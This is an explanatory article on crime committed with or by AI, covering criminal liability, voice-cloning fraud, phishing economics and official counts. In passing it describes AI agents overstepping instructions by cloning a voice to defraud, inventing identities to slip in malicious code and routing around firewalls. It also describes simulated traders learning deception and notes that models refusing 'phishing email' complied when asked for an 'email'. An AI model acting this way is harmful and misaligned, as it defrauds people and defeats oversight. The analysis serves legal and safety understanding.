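# Crime committed with or by artificial intelligence: the risks, who is liable, and what can be proved

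## What AI crime means and what a prosecutor has to prove

AI crime is a loose name for offences that involve artificial intelligence (AI), most often because somebody used it to commit them. Much of it is old crime committed with a new tool. A US federal judge recently sent a Florida man to prison over a fake endorsement deal. He used AI cloning software to trick the creators of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency built around a joke or a personality, out of more than a quarter of a million dollars (Phillips, 2026, *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*). Three other people have been indicted for allegedly impersonating company executives and attorneys, with faked media and cloned voices, in a $129 million scheme (Miller, 2026, *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme*). The charges against them have not been proved.

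Fraud was a crime long before software could imitate a voice. AI can change the link between a person and the harm. Someone may have built a tool that a stranger later misused, or asked an AI system for something lawful and got something else. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's 2026 guide for practising lawyers, notes that criminal law assumes a responsible human being is behind the wrongful act, an assumption that generative AI strains.

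### AI systems, agents and deepfakes

An AI system is software that produces text, images, predictions or actions from patterns learned from data, and not only from rules that a programmer wrote. A program that has learned from many recordings how speech sounds, and can then imitate one speaker, is an AI system, but a spreadsheet that adds up a column is not. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out, likewise requires that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The consolidated text of July 2026, which EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, keeps that wording. The provider is the company or person that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even if the system is free.

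An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. In an example from Krook (2026), *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, an agent asked about trains from Paris to London books the ticket as well as naming the best train. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the agent then plans and acts with much less human oversight than earlier software needed. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents that divide up a task and work on it together for long periods. In the older legal sense, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, but an AI agent is not a person in law.

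A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that it seems to show a real person or event. The AI Act's definition also covers real objects and places, so a faked photograph of a real building on fire would count. A cloned voice counts too. A deepfake is not necessarily criminal, and may be a harmless prank.

### Four places for AI in a crime

Countries have no common definition of AI crime and no common categories for recording it. The criminologist Marie-Helen Maras proposes one workable division into four categories in *AI crime*, an article published in January 2026 by UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute. Maras took the first three from David Wall's older classification of cybercrime and added the fourth.

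Crimes against the machine attack computers, networks or data. An attacker might add corrupted records to the training data of a bank's fraud filter so that the filter lets certain payments through. This category also includes malware written with AI and aimed at ordinary computers. Crimes using the machine are familiar offences committed with AI's help, such as the "grandparent" fraud, in which an elderly person gets a call, apparently from a grandchild in trouble, asking for money. In crimes in the machine, the content itself is illegal. Maras's example is Operation Cumberland, a 2025 investigation across 19 countries in which police arrested many people linked to an online platform for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Crimes by the machine are those that an autonomous AI system commits. At the start of 2026, Maras still called them an "anticipated evolution". Krook's example is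 an agent that goes beyond a lawful instruction and does something criminal.

One scheme can fall under several of these headings, since a thief may use an AI-written email to get a password and then use that password to break into a network. For a prosecutor, the most important distinction is between the last category and the rest. Tong (2025) uses a similar classification in *The New Actor* and points out that crimes with AI and crimes against AI both still begin with human criminal intent, and that humans collect the proceeds and bear the legal consequences. Even when a system is autonomous, a human may still be closely involved. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI could challenge how we define criminal behavior* describes a paper that separates "malicious alignment", where somebody misuses a system on purpose, from "emergent deviance", where weak oversight and poor prediction allow misconduct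 that nobody planned.

### The parts of an offence

For most crimes, the prosecution must prove two elements. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is what a person must do or fail to do. The fault element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that must accompany that conduct.

The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from the American Law Institute on which many US states have drawn, makes liability depend on a voluntary act or a failure to act. A failure to act counts only where the law creates a duty to act or expressly makes the failure enough for liability, so someone who overhears a scam call and does nothing has normally committed no crime. The Code defines an act as "a bodily movement" and a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and neither definition mentions software.

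In *Borden v. United States* (2021), which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court listed four states of mind in descending order of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Her examples were drivers. A driver who steers straight at a hated neighbour, wanting to hit him, acts with purpose, which English lawyers call intention. A driver fleeing a crime who sees a pedestrian in the way and keeps going acts with knowledge. This driver would prefer a clear road but is aware that a collision is "practically certain to follow", a phrase from the opinion quoted in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*.

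A reckless driver realises that it is dangerous to speed past a school at closing time and does it anyway. The *Model Penal Code* defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent driver doesn't notice the danger, though a reasonable person would have. The difference is awareness, so much of the argument about AI is over what the person realised the system might do.

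Strict liability is the lowest level, where the prosecution doesn't have to prove any fault. The Code limits it to minor violations and to statutes whose legislators plainly meant to impose it. If the definition of an offence doesn't mention fault, the Code by default requires at least recklessness.

Some offences also require a result. In a homicide case, the prosecution must prove that someone died and that the defendant's conduct caused the death. Other offences are complete as soon as the person has done the forbidden thing, whatever happens next.

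A person can also be guilty, through complicity, of a crime that somebody else carries out. In English law, according to Krook, an accessory must encourage or assist the offender, and must intend to do so while knowing the facts that make the act criminal. Very little encouragement is enough. In *R v Gianetto* (1997) the Court of Appeal gave the example of a husband who answers "oh goody" when another man says he is going to kill the husband's wife. The mental requirement is harder to meet. US federal law also requires an affirmative act and an intention to make the crime succeed. If the person who physically commits the act doesn't know it is criminal, such as a courier with a sealed parcel, the law treats them as an innocent agent and can hold whoever sent them responsible.

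Courts may not punish conduct that no law forbade when it took place. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains this rule, and the US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws. Judges therefore cannot stretch an offence to cover a new technology merely because the harm is obvious. For example, a sexual deepfake of an adult, which falls within Maras's category of illegal content, is a crime only in jurisdictions that have made that kind of abuse an offence. The prosecution must also prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. English judges tell juries that they must be sure of guilt. The American rule rests on the reasoning, quoted in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report 2 First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2*, that criminal law would lose its moral force if people had to wonder whether courts were condemning the innocent.

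### A cloned voice

Suppose a man in Leeds finds a clip of a student's voice online, feeds it to a cloning program and rings her mother. The cloned voice sobs that there has been an accident and that she needs £4,000 at once, and the mother pays. Y102.5 Charleston's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) reports a similar case, in which scammers cloned a daughter's voice, staged a fake kidnapping and got $5,400 from her mother.

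The caller in Leeds has committed fraud by false representation under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and carries up to ten years in prison. The criminal conduct is the lie rather than the voice cloning. A representation can be implied, so sobbing in the voice of the person he is imitating is enough, even if he never gives a name. He also commits the offence if he types the script and lets software speak it, because section 2(5) covers a representation submitted to a system designed to "receive, convey or respond to communications".

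To establish fault, the prosecution must prove that he was dishonest, that he knew the representation was or might be untrue, and that he meant to gain money by it or cause a loss. All of this is easy to infer from what he did. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Fraud Act 2006* guidance, prosecutors need not prove any consequence of the fraud, so the man is guilty even if the mother disbelieves the call and hangs up. Any payment she makes matters when the court decides on sentence and compensation. If she had rushed out to her car and died in a collision, and prosecutors had charged manslaughter, they would have to prove that the call caused her death.

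A friend who lends his bank account for the payment is an accessory if he knows what it is for, but not if he believes the money comes from the sale of a bicycle. The statute's age does not help the caller, because Parliament wrote it in 2006 in general terms that already covered what he did.

The prosecution has to make the jury sure that this man made the call and that the daughter did not. It does not have to prove that he used AI, because he would be just as guilty if he had hired an actress. Maras notes that in many such frauds AI use is only suspected, based on victims' reports that they heard a relative's voice.

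### If the toolmaker knew

The firm selling the cloning program may know from complaints that some of its customers make these calls. Section 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006* makes it an offence to make or supply an article for use in fraud, and section 8 extends "article" to programs and data. The conduct is easy to prove, since the firm did make and supply the program. Fault is harder to prove, because the firm must know that the program is designed or adapted for fraud, or intend that customers use it that way. The official note on section 7 gives the example of a device that makes electricity meters malfunction, which has little honest use. A cloning program can also dub films or speak for people who have lost their voices, so the firm could know that some buyers are fraudsters without knowing that the program was designed or adapted for fraud.

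American law reaches a similar result through the rules on complicity. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico had sued seven gun manufacturers for aiding illegal sales to traffickers. The suit was civil, but it depended on the criminal test for aiding and abetting, which the justices unanimously found Mexico had not met. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods, or by failing to take steps that might have stopped them.

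The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. On the Court's figures, each month's supply would have lasted an average physician at least 25 years. The pharmacy also offered him discounts and pressed him to buy more after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. Just Security finds the same distinction in newer cases. Staff at the website Backpage rewrote prostitution advertisements to get them past moderators, and its officers were convicted or pleaded guilty. According to the indictment, FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings. It gave them no special help, however, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

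A voice-cloning firm that sells to everyone on the same terms is probably safe from a complicity charge in the United States, even if it is indifferent to the victims. A firm whose support staff coach a customer on getting a cloned voice past a bank's checks is at much greater risk. The evidence distinguishing the two would be internal messages, product decisions and records of who asked for what.

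### If the agent chose the trick

In another version of the Leeds example, the man is honest. He has an AI agent with access to his phone line and address book, and he tells it to raise £4,000 for his charity run by Friday, expecting it to send polite emails. Instead, the agent finds the clip of the student, clones her voice and rings her mother.

The mother hears the same call and loses the same money, but the case against him fails on the first element. Section 2 requires a person to make a false representation, and he made none. Section 2(5) helps when somebody submits a false statement to a machine, but here the machine produced it. A prosecutor might argue that the call counts as his because the agent was working for him, though how far the law should attribute an agent's acts to its user is disputed. Even if that argument succeeded, the case would fail on the fault element, because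 he did not know about the call and so neither knew that its content might be false nor acted dishonestly.

Complicity does not make him liable, because it requires an offence for him to have assisted, and Krook notes that an AI agent lacks legal personhood, the capacity to act in the legal sense and a guilty mind. The innocent-agent rule does not apply either. It would cover the original fraudster, who uses software much as he might use an unwitting messenger, but in this version nobody using the software has the criminal intent. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers could not predict. One of Krook's remedies is strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge. Prosecutors would then not have to prove fault, but only a legislature could make that change for fraud, and it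 would cover only calls made after the new law took effect.

Small changes to the facts would revive the case against him. If he had told the agent to get the money by any means and not to tell him how, an American prosecutor could argue willful blindness, meaning that he deliberately avoided learning the facts. The *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge, unless the person actually believes it is false. If the agent had faked a voice the week before, and he had seen the transcript and left the agent running, he could hardly claim it had never occurred to him that it might do so again.

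## How AI changes the cost and reach of crime

Voice-cloning software lets more people commit the same offence and lets each of them reach more victims. The caller in Leeds could have hired an actress instead, but he would have had to find one who sounded like the student, pay her for every call and trust her not to go to the police. The software removes most of these obstacles, and once he has set it up for one family he can use it on a thousand others.

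Criminologists explained such shifts long before AI. Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, holds that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. The theory takes the number of likely offenders as given and looks for the causes of crime in targets and guardians (Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026). For example, burglary can rise because more houses stand empty during the day, even if nobody has become more dishonest. In 2005 the criminologist Majid Yar questioned whether a theory about people meeting at one place and time could apply to the internet, though later research partly supported using it there.

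Situational crime prevention aims to make offending harder and riskier, reduce its rewards and provocations, and remove the excuses for it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) summarises research finding that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. AI can make nearly all of this harder to achieve.

### What becomes easier

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access, shows the change in cost most clearly. Criminals have long been able to send generic messages almost for free. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one person, was about four times as successful in an experiment cited in *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019), but somebody had to research each victim. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) found that a language model could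 write a personalised email for less than a cent, or a few cents with a more advanced model.

Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI-written phishing emails work. They recruited 101 people, mostly students and others with university ties, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group received ordinary spam, toned down until it passed the email filters, and 12% clicked the link. The second received an email that human experts had written to appeal to students and researchers in general, and 54% clicked. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for each person, then wrote and sent a message without human help, and 54% clicked. In the fourth group, where a person could correct the tool's work, 56% clicked.

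With about 25 people in each group, one click changes a group's result by four percentage points, so the trial is too small to rank the last three methods. It shows that the tool came close to the experts and did far better than the spam. But the participants had signed up for a study, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than handing over money. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email".

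Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found little sign that AI had let beginners do technical work previously beyond them. This evidence from criminals themselves makes it less clear that low-skilled attackers benefit, as Hazell expected they would. Beginners already had ready-made scripts, which served them better than AI-written code, and coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program. AI had made more difference to crime that was already heavily automated, such as running social media bots, manipulating search rankings and some kinds of romance scam.

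The researchers excluded organised crime groups and state hackers, so their finding covers only the ordinary criminal underground. It may also soon be out of date. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe tests in mid-2026 in which AI agents broke into real systems with nobody directing the attack. Such an agent would give a beginner access to far more skill than a coding assistant did.

AI also makes it easier to keep a deception going. In 2019 King and colleagues doubted that software could manipulate one person over a long period, because chatbots were poor at conversation. They expected criminals to use bots to find susceptible people and then take over the conversation themselves. Language models have since removed much of that limitation. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, which records discussions among experts at a UK workshop, notes that romance scammers use these models to write emotionally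 persuasive messages, test different phrasings and talk to several victims at once in different languages.

AI can put distance between the offender and the act. King and colleagues give the example of drug smuggling by submarine. Between 2000 and 2016, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, won more than 500 cases against smugglers who used crewed submarines, with sentences averaging ten years. An uncrewed submarine has nobody aboard to arrest, and its software may hold no trace of who sent it.

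AI can also distance offenders psychologically from their crimes. Criminologists use the term "neutralisation" for the excuses offenders make to quiet their consciences. In *A Review of Crime at Machine Speed*, Bailo, Sirignano and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI supplies new ones, such as "the model generated it". That is a plausible reading of the cases they collected, but they did not interview offenders to test it.

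### The offender's arithmetic

A simple formula shows why the cost of an attempt matters so much:

profit = N(pv − c) − F

Here N is the number of attempts, p the proportion that succeed, v the average amount gained from a success and c the cost of each attempt. F is the fixed cost, such as building or renting the software. The numbers in this table are invented, with v set at $2,000 and F at zero.

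| Campaign | Attempts | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 1,000 | 0.1% | $1.50 | $500 |
| Automated | 100,000 | 0.1% | $0.05 | $195,000 |
| Hand-made, ten times less convincing | 1,000 | 0.01% | $1.50 | −$1,300 |
| Automated, ten times less convincing | 100,000 | 0.01% | $0.05 | $15,000 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, an attempt brings in $2 on average. The hand-made attempt costs $1.50 and leaves a profit of 50 cents, while the automated one leaves $1.95, and the offender can make a hundred times as many. An attempt breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the amount a success brings in, so the hand-made campaign needs one success in about 1,333 attempts and the automated one needs one in 40,000. Automated fraud can therefore be profitable even when it is much less convincing than a skilled human's work, and the trial by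 Heiding and colleagues suggests that it need not be much less convincing.

Fixed costs matter most for weak campaigns. If the software cost $20,000, the less convincing automated campaign would lose $5,000, while the more convincing one would still make $175,000.

By the same formula, a preventive check that added one dollar to the cost of each attempt would cut the better automated campaign's profit to $95,000 and leave the weaker one with a loss of $85,000. Some offenders would then look for another route, which criminologists call displacement.

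The formula leaves out detection. It counts every extra attempt as worthwhile if pv exceeds c, but each message also gives someone a chance to raise the alarm. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models an attacker who needs one employee to click before any person or filter notices. It assumes that 3% of messages get a click, staff report 1.5% and filters catch 1%. The attacker's chance of getting in unnoticed is then at most 28%.

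If AI writes as well as a human spear-phisher, the model uses a 30% click rate and a 0.5% staff report rate, which gives an attacker who sends nine messages an 84% chance of success. If filters also improve and catch 25% of messages, the attacker's best chance falls back to 28%, and sending more than two messages lowers it. The click, report and filter rates are assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that 25% may be optimistic.

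The calculation also leaves out bank controls. If the better automated campaign persuades 100 people to pay but their banks stop 90 of the payments, the profit falls to $15,000, the same as if the messages had persuaded only 10 people.

The offender must also move the money. A hundred successes put $200,000 into accounts that police can trace, so the offender needs accounts in other names and people to empty them. Hughes and colleagues list cashing out, administration and dealing with customers among the main obstacles to growth for many cybercrime businesses. AI may make cashing out easier too. Bailo and colleagues describe offenders who combine real and invented personal details into a new identity and use it to open bank accounts.

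### What researchers forecast

King and colleagues published the first systematic review of crime committed with AI. They searched five databases in October 2017. A general search mostly returned work on policing, so they searched again for each area of crime in *Archbold*, the standard handbook for English criminal lawyers. They included only acts that were plausible with existing technology, required AI as an essential factor and were crimes under domestic law.

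The review found significant material on five areas of crime: commerce and financial markets, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and theft and fraud, including forgery and impersonation. It found nothing significant on nine others, including money laundering. The review therefore shows what concerned academics in 2017, when the main evidence was experimental. In one experiment, software wrote phishing messages tailored to individual social media users. In another, trading agents in a simulated market learned to mislead other traders by placing orders they would never carry out.

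King and colleagues drew four concerns from this literature. The first is emergence, meaning that a system may behave in ways its designers did not expect. Nobody told the simulated traders to deceive, but they kept placing false orders because those orders turned out to be profitable. The second is liability, as in the charity run in Leeds, where nobody had the guilty mind that fraud requires. The third is monitoring, which is difficult because bots are cheaper to deploy than to investigate, and because a scheme may run across several platforms that each see only part of it. The fourth is psychology, which covers software that wins a person's trust to manipulate them, and the more speculative worry that robots might make sexual offences seem normal.

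*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) reports on a two-day workshop at which 31 experts considered threats over the following 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector, including police and defence, and seven from private companies. In small groups, they ranked possible crimes on four criteria: harm, criminal profit, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. For each criterion, they placed notes naming the crimes on a grid with few spaces at the extremes and many in the middle.

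The organisers then added achievability to difficulty of stopping, added harm to profit, and took the lower of the two sums, so a crime had to be both likely and damaging to rank high. Of the 20 crimes the paper describes (its abstract counts 18 categories), six reached the top band: audio and video impersonation, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Impersonation came first overall. The press release's headline, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), is a little stronger than the result, because the paper treats crimes in the same band as similarly concerning.

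Bailo and colleagues studied actual incidents. They searched academic databases for work from January 2010 to October 2025, along with police advisories, company reports and journalism, and accepted an incident only if at least two independent sources supported it. They chose eleven cases to show how offences work, and say the cases cannot show how common such offences are. The list is also more varied than its title suggests, since two cases concern unreliable AI tools used by police and a third is a ransomware prototype that researchers had not seen in wide use. From the rest, Bailo and colleagues conclude that AI mostly amplifies and coordinates what people already intend to do.

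The forecasts about impersonation and tailored phishing have come true. King and colleagues wrote about voice software that needed a 20-minute recording, whereas Bailo and colleagues describe systems that need a few seconds. UNICRI (2026) says AI has made cybercrime "more successful, efficient, and scalable than ever before". The forum evidence supports the claim about scale better than it supports any claim that AI has turned newcomers into hackers.

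The experts at the workshop did less well on sexual offences. Their list of 20 crimes left out sexual deepfakes, and they rated AI-assisted stalking low because it targets one person at a time. King and colleagues had already warned that people would use synthetic pornography for harassment. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* reports that AI-enabled offending is accelerating in child sexual abuse material as well as in financial crime. The workshop's method favoured crimes against many people at once, so the experts overlooked that cheap tools would also multiply crimes against individuals.

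Driverless vehicles have not become a common weapon, although the 15-year period the workshop considered runs until 2034. The closest case in Bailo and colleagues' list involves criminal groups in Latin America using drones for smuggling, surveillance and attacks. The workshop had put autonomous attack drones only in the middle band. In 2019 the evidence for emergence came from simulations, but it now includes agents that broke into real systems in 2026.

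### A criminology of machines

In this work, AI is mostly a tool. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists should also study AI agents as actors. He adopts the view that agency is a matter of degree and depends on whether a system interacts with its surroundings, acts without constant instruction and adapts. He does not claim that AI agents are conscious.

Campedelli's main concern is AI agents that interact, because a group may produce an outcome that no designer wanted and no single agent would have reached. Pricing algorithms in the German petrol market, for example, learned to keep prices high without instructions to collude. He distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect of a system, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a rule of any kind, and from criminal behaviour. Deviant behaviour may give early warning of the other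 two.

Campedelli also doubts that existing theories of crime will be enough to explain offending by AI agents. Differential association and social learning theory hold that people learn crime from those around them, through imitation and reward. Agents may copy one another much faster than people do, and they feel no guilt. He adds a mathematical argument that models trained increasingly on text from other models will drift away from human behaviour unless their training includes enough human data. The argument shows how drift could happen, but not that it has made any agent commit an offence.

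Campedelli anticipates the objections that agents are not autonomous enough to matter, that the problem is too remote, and that machines trained on human data will behave like humans. He answers the first two by pointing to agents already at work in business and to harmful behaviour in experiments and markets, and the third with the argument about drift. His real-world examples were weak support for a new discipline because, by his own account, they predate generative AI. The 2026 incidents have strengthened his case against the first two objections.

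The opposing view is that existing criminological theories fit crime involving AI. Tong regards crimes with AI and crimes against AI as a more sophisticated form of cybercrime. *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* similarly treats future crime as, typically, a new method of offending that existing law can cover, but concedes that this may limit thinking about the longer term. This view is clearly right for the cloned voice in Leeds. It is less useful when no human intended the harm, and Tong accepts that theory will have to adapt as AI systems become more capable.

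Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 11 families of criminological theory with 18 incidents involving AI agents. They found that theories about opportunity and control applied better to the agents than theories that depend on emotion or social attachment. Routine activity theory, for example, does not need to explain why an offender wants to offend, so it works for an agent that may not want anything. They also found that Robert Merton's 1938 idea that people who cannot reach a goal by approved means may invent others was useful, because agents in the incidents did much the same when a firewall or a missing file blocked the permitted route.

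Their sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and they claim that the theories are plausible, not that they have proved cause. Even so, the result suggests that Campedelli is right to doubt the learning theories and that prevention can start from the older ones. In one of the tests, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer, a capable guardian in Cohen and Felson's sense, refused.

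## How much AI-enabled fraud and hacking has been recorded

The most detailed official count of AI-related crime comes from the FBI, which classed about 2% of the complaints it received in 2025 as AI-related. For the same year, INTERPOL linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa. Much of the gap probably comes from how each organisation decided that AI was involved, though crime also differs between the US and Africa.

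### The FBI's count

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's website for reporting online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) were AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related if its information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add descriptive data, but the definition doesn't require anyone to establish what software the offender used. A man's complaint that a caller must have cloned his grandson's voice would count even if the caller was just a good mimic. Read literally, the definition also covers an investor who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" with no AI in it. It leaves out a victim who answered a well-written email without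 considering whether AI had written it.

The share varies a great deal by type of crime:

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Romance and "relative in distress" fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
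| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |

Phishing ranks last for recorded AI use, although a language model can write a tailored phishing email for a few cents. The victim sees only the finished text, and so has little evidence that AI wrote it. The same is usually true of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. A video of a celebrity endorsing an investment is easier to recognise afterwards as a fake.

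Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, about 71%. Victims lost more than $8 billion to investment fraud of all kinds. The FBI takes the difference as a sign that many of them do not realise how far AI is involved. That may be right, but the difference would also exist if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, where losses are large, makes up a larger share of AI-related complaints. Among investment fraud complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 for those labelled AI-related and $117,000 for the rest.

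The figures cannot establish a trend. The report's three-year comparison for victims over 60 marks the AI label as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024. If the 2026 total is higher, one reason may be that more people have heard of voice cloning. The rows in the breakdown by type of crime add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints.

### Europol and INTERPOL

Europol, the European Union's police agency, gives no comparable count. Its report *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations that the agency supported in 2025 and on its specialists' knowledge, which it describes as primarily qualitative material. Investigators and analysts therefore decide case by case whether AI played a part. They can see more of a crime than its victim can, but they only see cases big enough to reach them.

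They report that fraud networks use AI to write code and call-centre scripts, and that voice chatbots screen victims before a human takes over. King and colleagues expected this division of labour in 2019. Europol is less consistent on AI agents. Its chapter on fraud calls them "a developing driver for crime", while its closing chapter says criminals have already begun using agents that can carry out whole criminal workflows with little or no human involvement. It gives no figures for either claim.

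The size of a fraud operation is poor evidence that it relied on AI. Europol doesn't mention AI in its largest example of industrial fraud, a "SIM farm" of about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 mobile phone cards. Police arrested seven Latvians over it in October 2025. The group rented the farm to other criminals, who used it to create more than 49 million online accounts.

INTERPOL (2026) says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but its March announcement of the finding does not explain how it reached the figure. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* reports the same ratio as something investigators believe. The ratio also matches one from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, though INTERPOL may have reached its figure independently.

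The method behind the Chainalysis figure is clearer. According to Investment Executive, the firm took known scammers and picked out those who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Those operations took an estimated $3.2 million each, against $719,000 for the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* correctly calls this 4.5 times more revenue rather than profit, since the figures leave out what the scammers spent.

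The comparison cannot show that AI caused the difference either, because large, well-run operations are more likely to buy specialist tools. A scammer who uses a free chatbot, or pays for one with a stolen card, falls into the "traditional" group.

Some of these qualifications are lost when the figures are repeated. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, attributes a 1,400% surge in cases and $14 billion in losses to scams using AI tools. Chainalysis had compared AI-linked operations with others, so it did not think AI was behind every scam. The entry carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

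The African figure comes from INTERPOL's survey of member countries. OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* says the survey gathered the views of police, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities, and that reported losses rose from $192 million to $484 million. It gives the number of countries as 26, but INTERPOL gives it as 36. INTERPOL also describes readiness for AI in the region's police forces as "alarmingly low", so it is hard to know how reliably they could tell that AI was involved. The 55% is better evidence of what officials believe than of how many offences used AI.

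INTERPOL also quotes an estimate of $442 billion in worldwide fraud losses, which it attributes to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an anti-fraud organisation. The estimate covers all organised fraud and scams, with or without AI.

### What the AI companies can see

Staff at AI companies can read what a suspicious user asked for and what the system produced, which victims don't see. The company therefore labels the case itself, using its own records.

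Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) that a single criminal had used its coding agent to break into the networks of at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, choose which data to steal and write the extortion demands. Some demands exceeded $500,000. In another case, a person who apparently could not write working malware alone had used Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it for $400 to $1,200 a copy. This second case is a clear exception to the finding by Hughes and colleagues that AI had helped beginners little.

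In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The model made up some of its results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check them.

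OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company had stopped more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that most were adding AI to old methods to work faster. It also estimates that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them.

None of these numbers is a crime rate. The companies choose which cases to publish, and banning an account doesn't mean that anyone was convicted. They usually know little about whether a victim paid. They can also miss fraud in their own records, because a request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or an honest business. They can't see what their competitors' users do, or what people do with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that people can run them on their own computers.

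Police have the opposite difficulty, because they may have the victim, the payment and the bank account but not the offender's computer. Many forms have no field for AI, and IC3's figures had no such category before 2025. Officers also have little reason to find out whether AI was used if the offence is the same either way, as it was with the caller in Leeds.

Another count comes from online platforms' tips about child sexual exploitation. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that many of these reports do not establish AI's role.

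### One set of cases, several shares

Suppose that investigators knew everything about 1,000 frauds. The numbers here are invented.

| What AI did | Cases | Share if this row and those below it count as "AI-related" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | – |
| Drafted or polished one email | 250 | 40% |
| Faked the voice or face that persuaded the victim | 100 | 15% |
| Held most of the conversation with the victim | 40 | 5% |
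| Ran the scheme, from choosing victims to collecting the money | 10 | 1% |

AI was involved in 40% of these frauds and ran 1% of them, and a newspaper could truthfully report either figure. If AI-enabled crime means an offence in which an AI system does, or substantially helps with, part of the criminal conduct, the figure is probably 15%. Even that is open to argument, because the criminal conduct in fraud is the false statement, and an AI system that drafted the one email containing the lie has arguably done the most important part.

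Victims do not always know whether AI was used, however. Suppose half of the 100 people deceived by a fake voice or face later realise it, and nobody else in the lower rows notices any AI. Another 20 victims, all from the top row, mention AI because the fraudster was selling a fake AI product. Counting the complaints that mention AI then gives 70 cases, or 7%, of which 20 are wrongly included. If publicity about deepfakes helps all 100 to recognise the fake, the figure rises to 12% although the crimes are the same.

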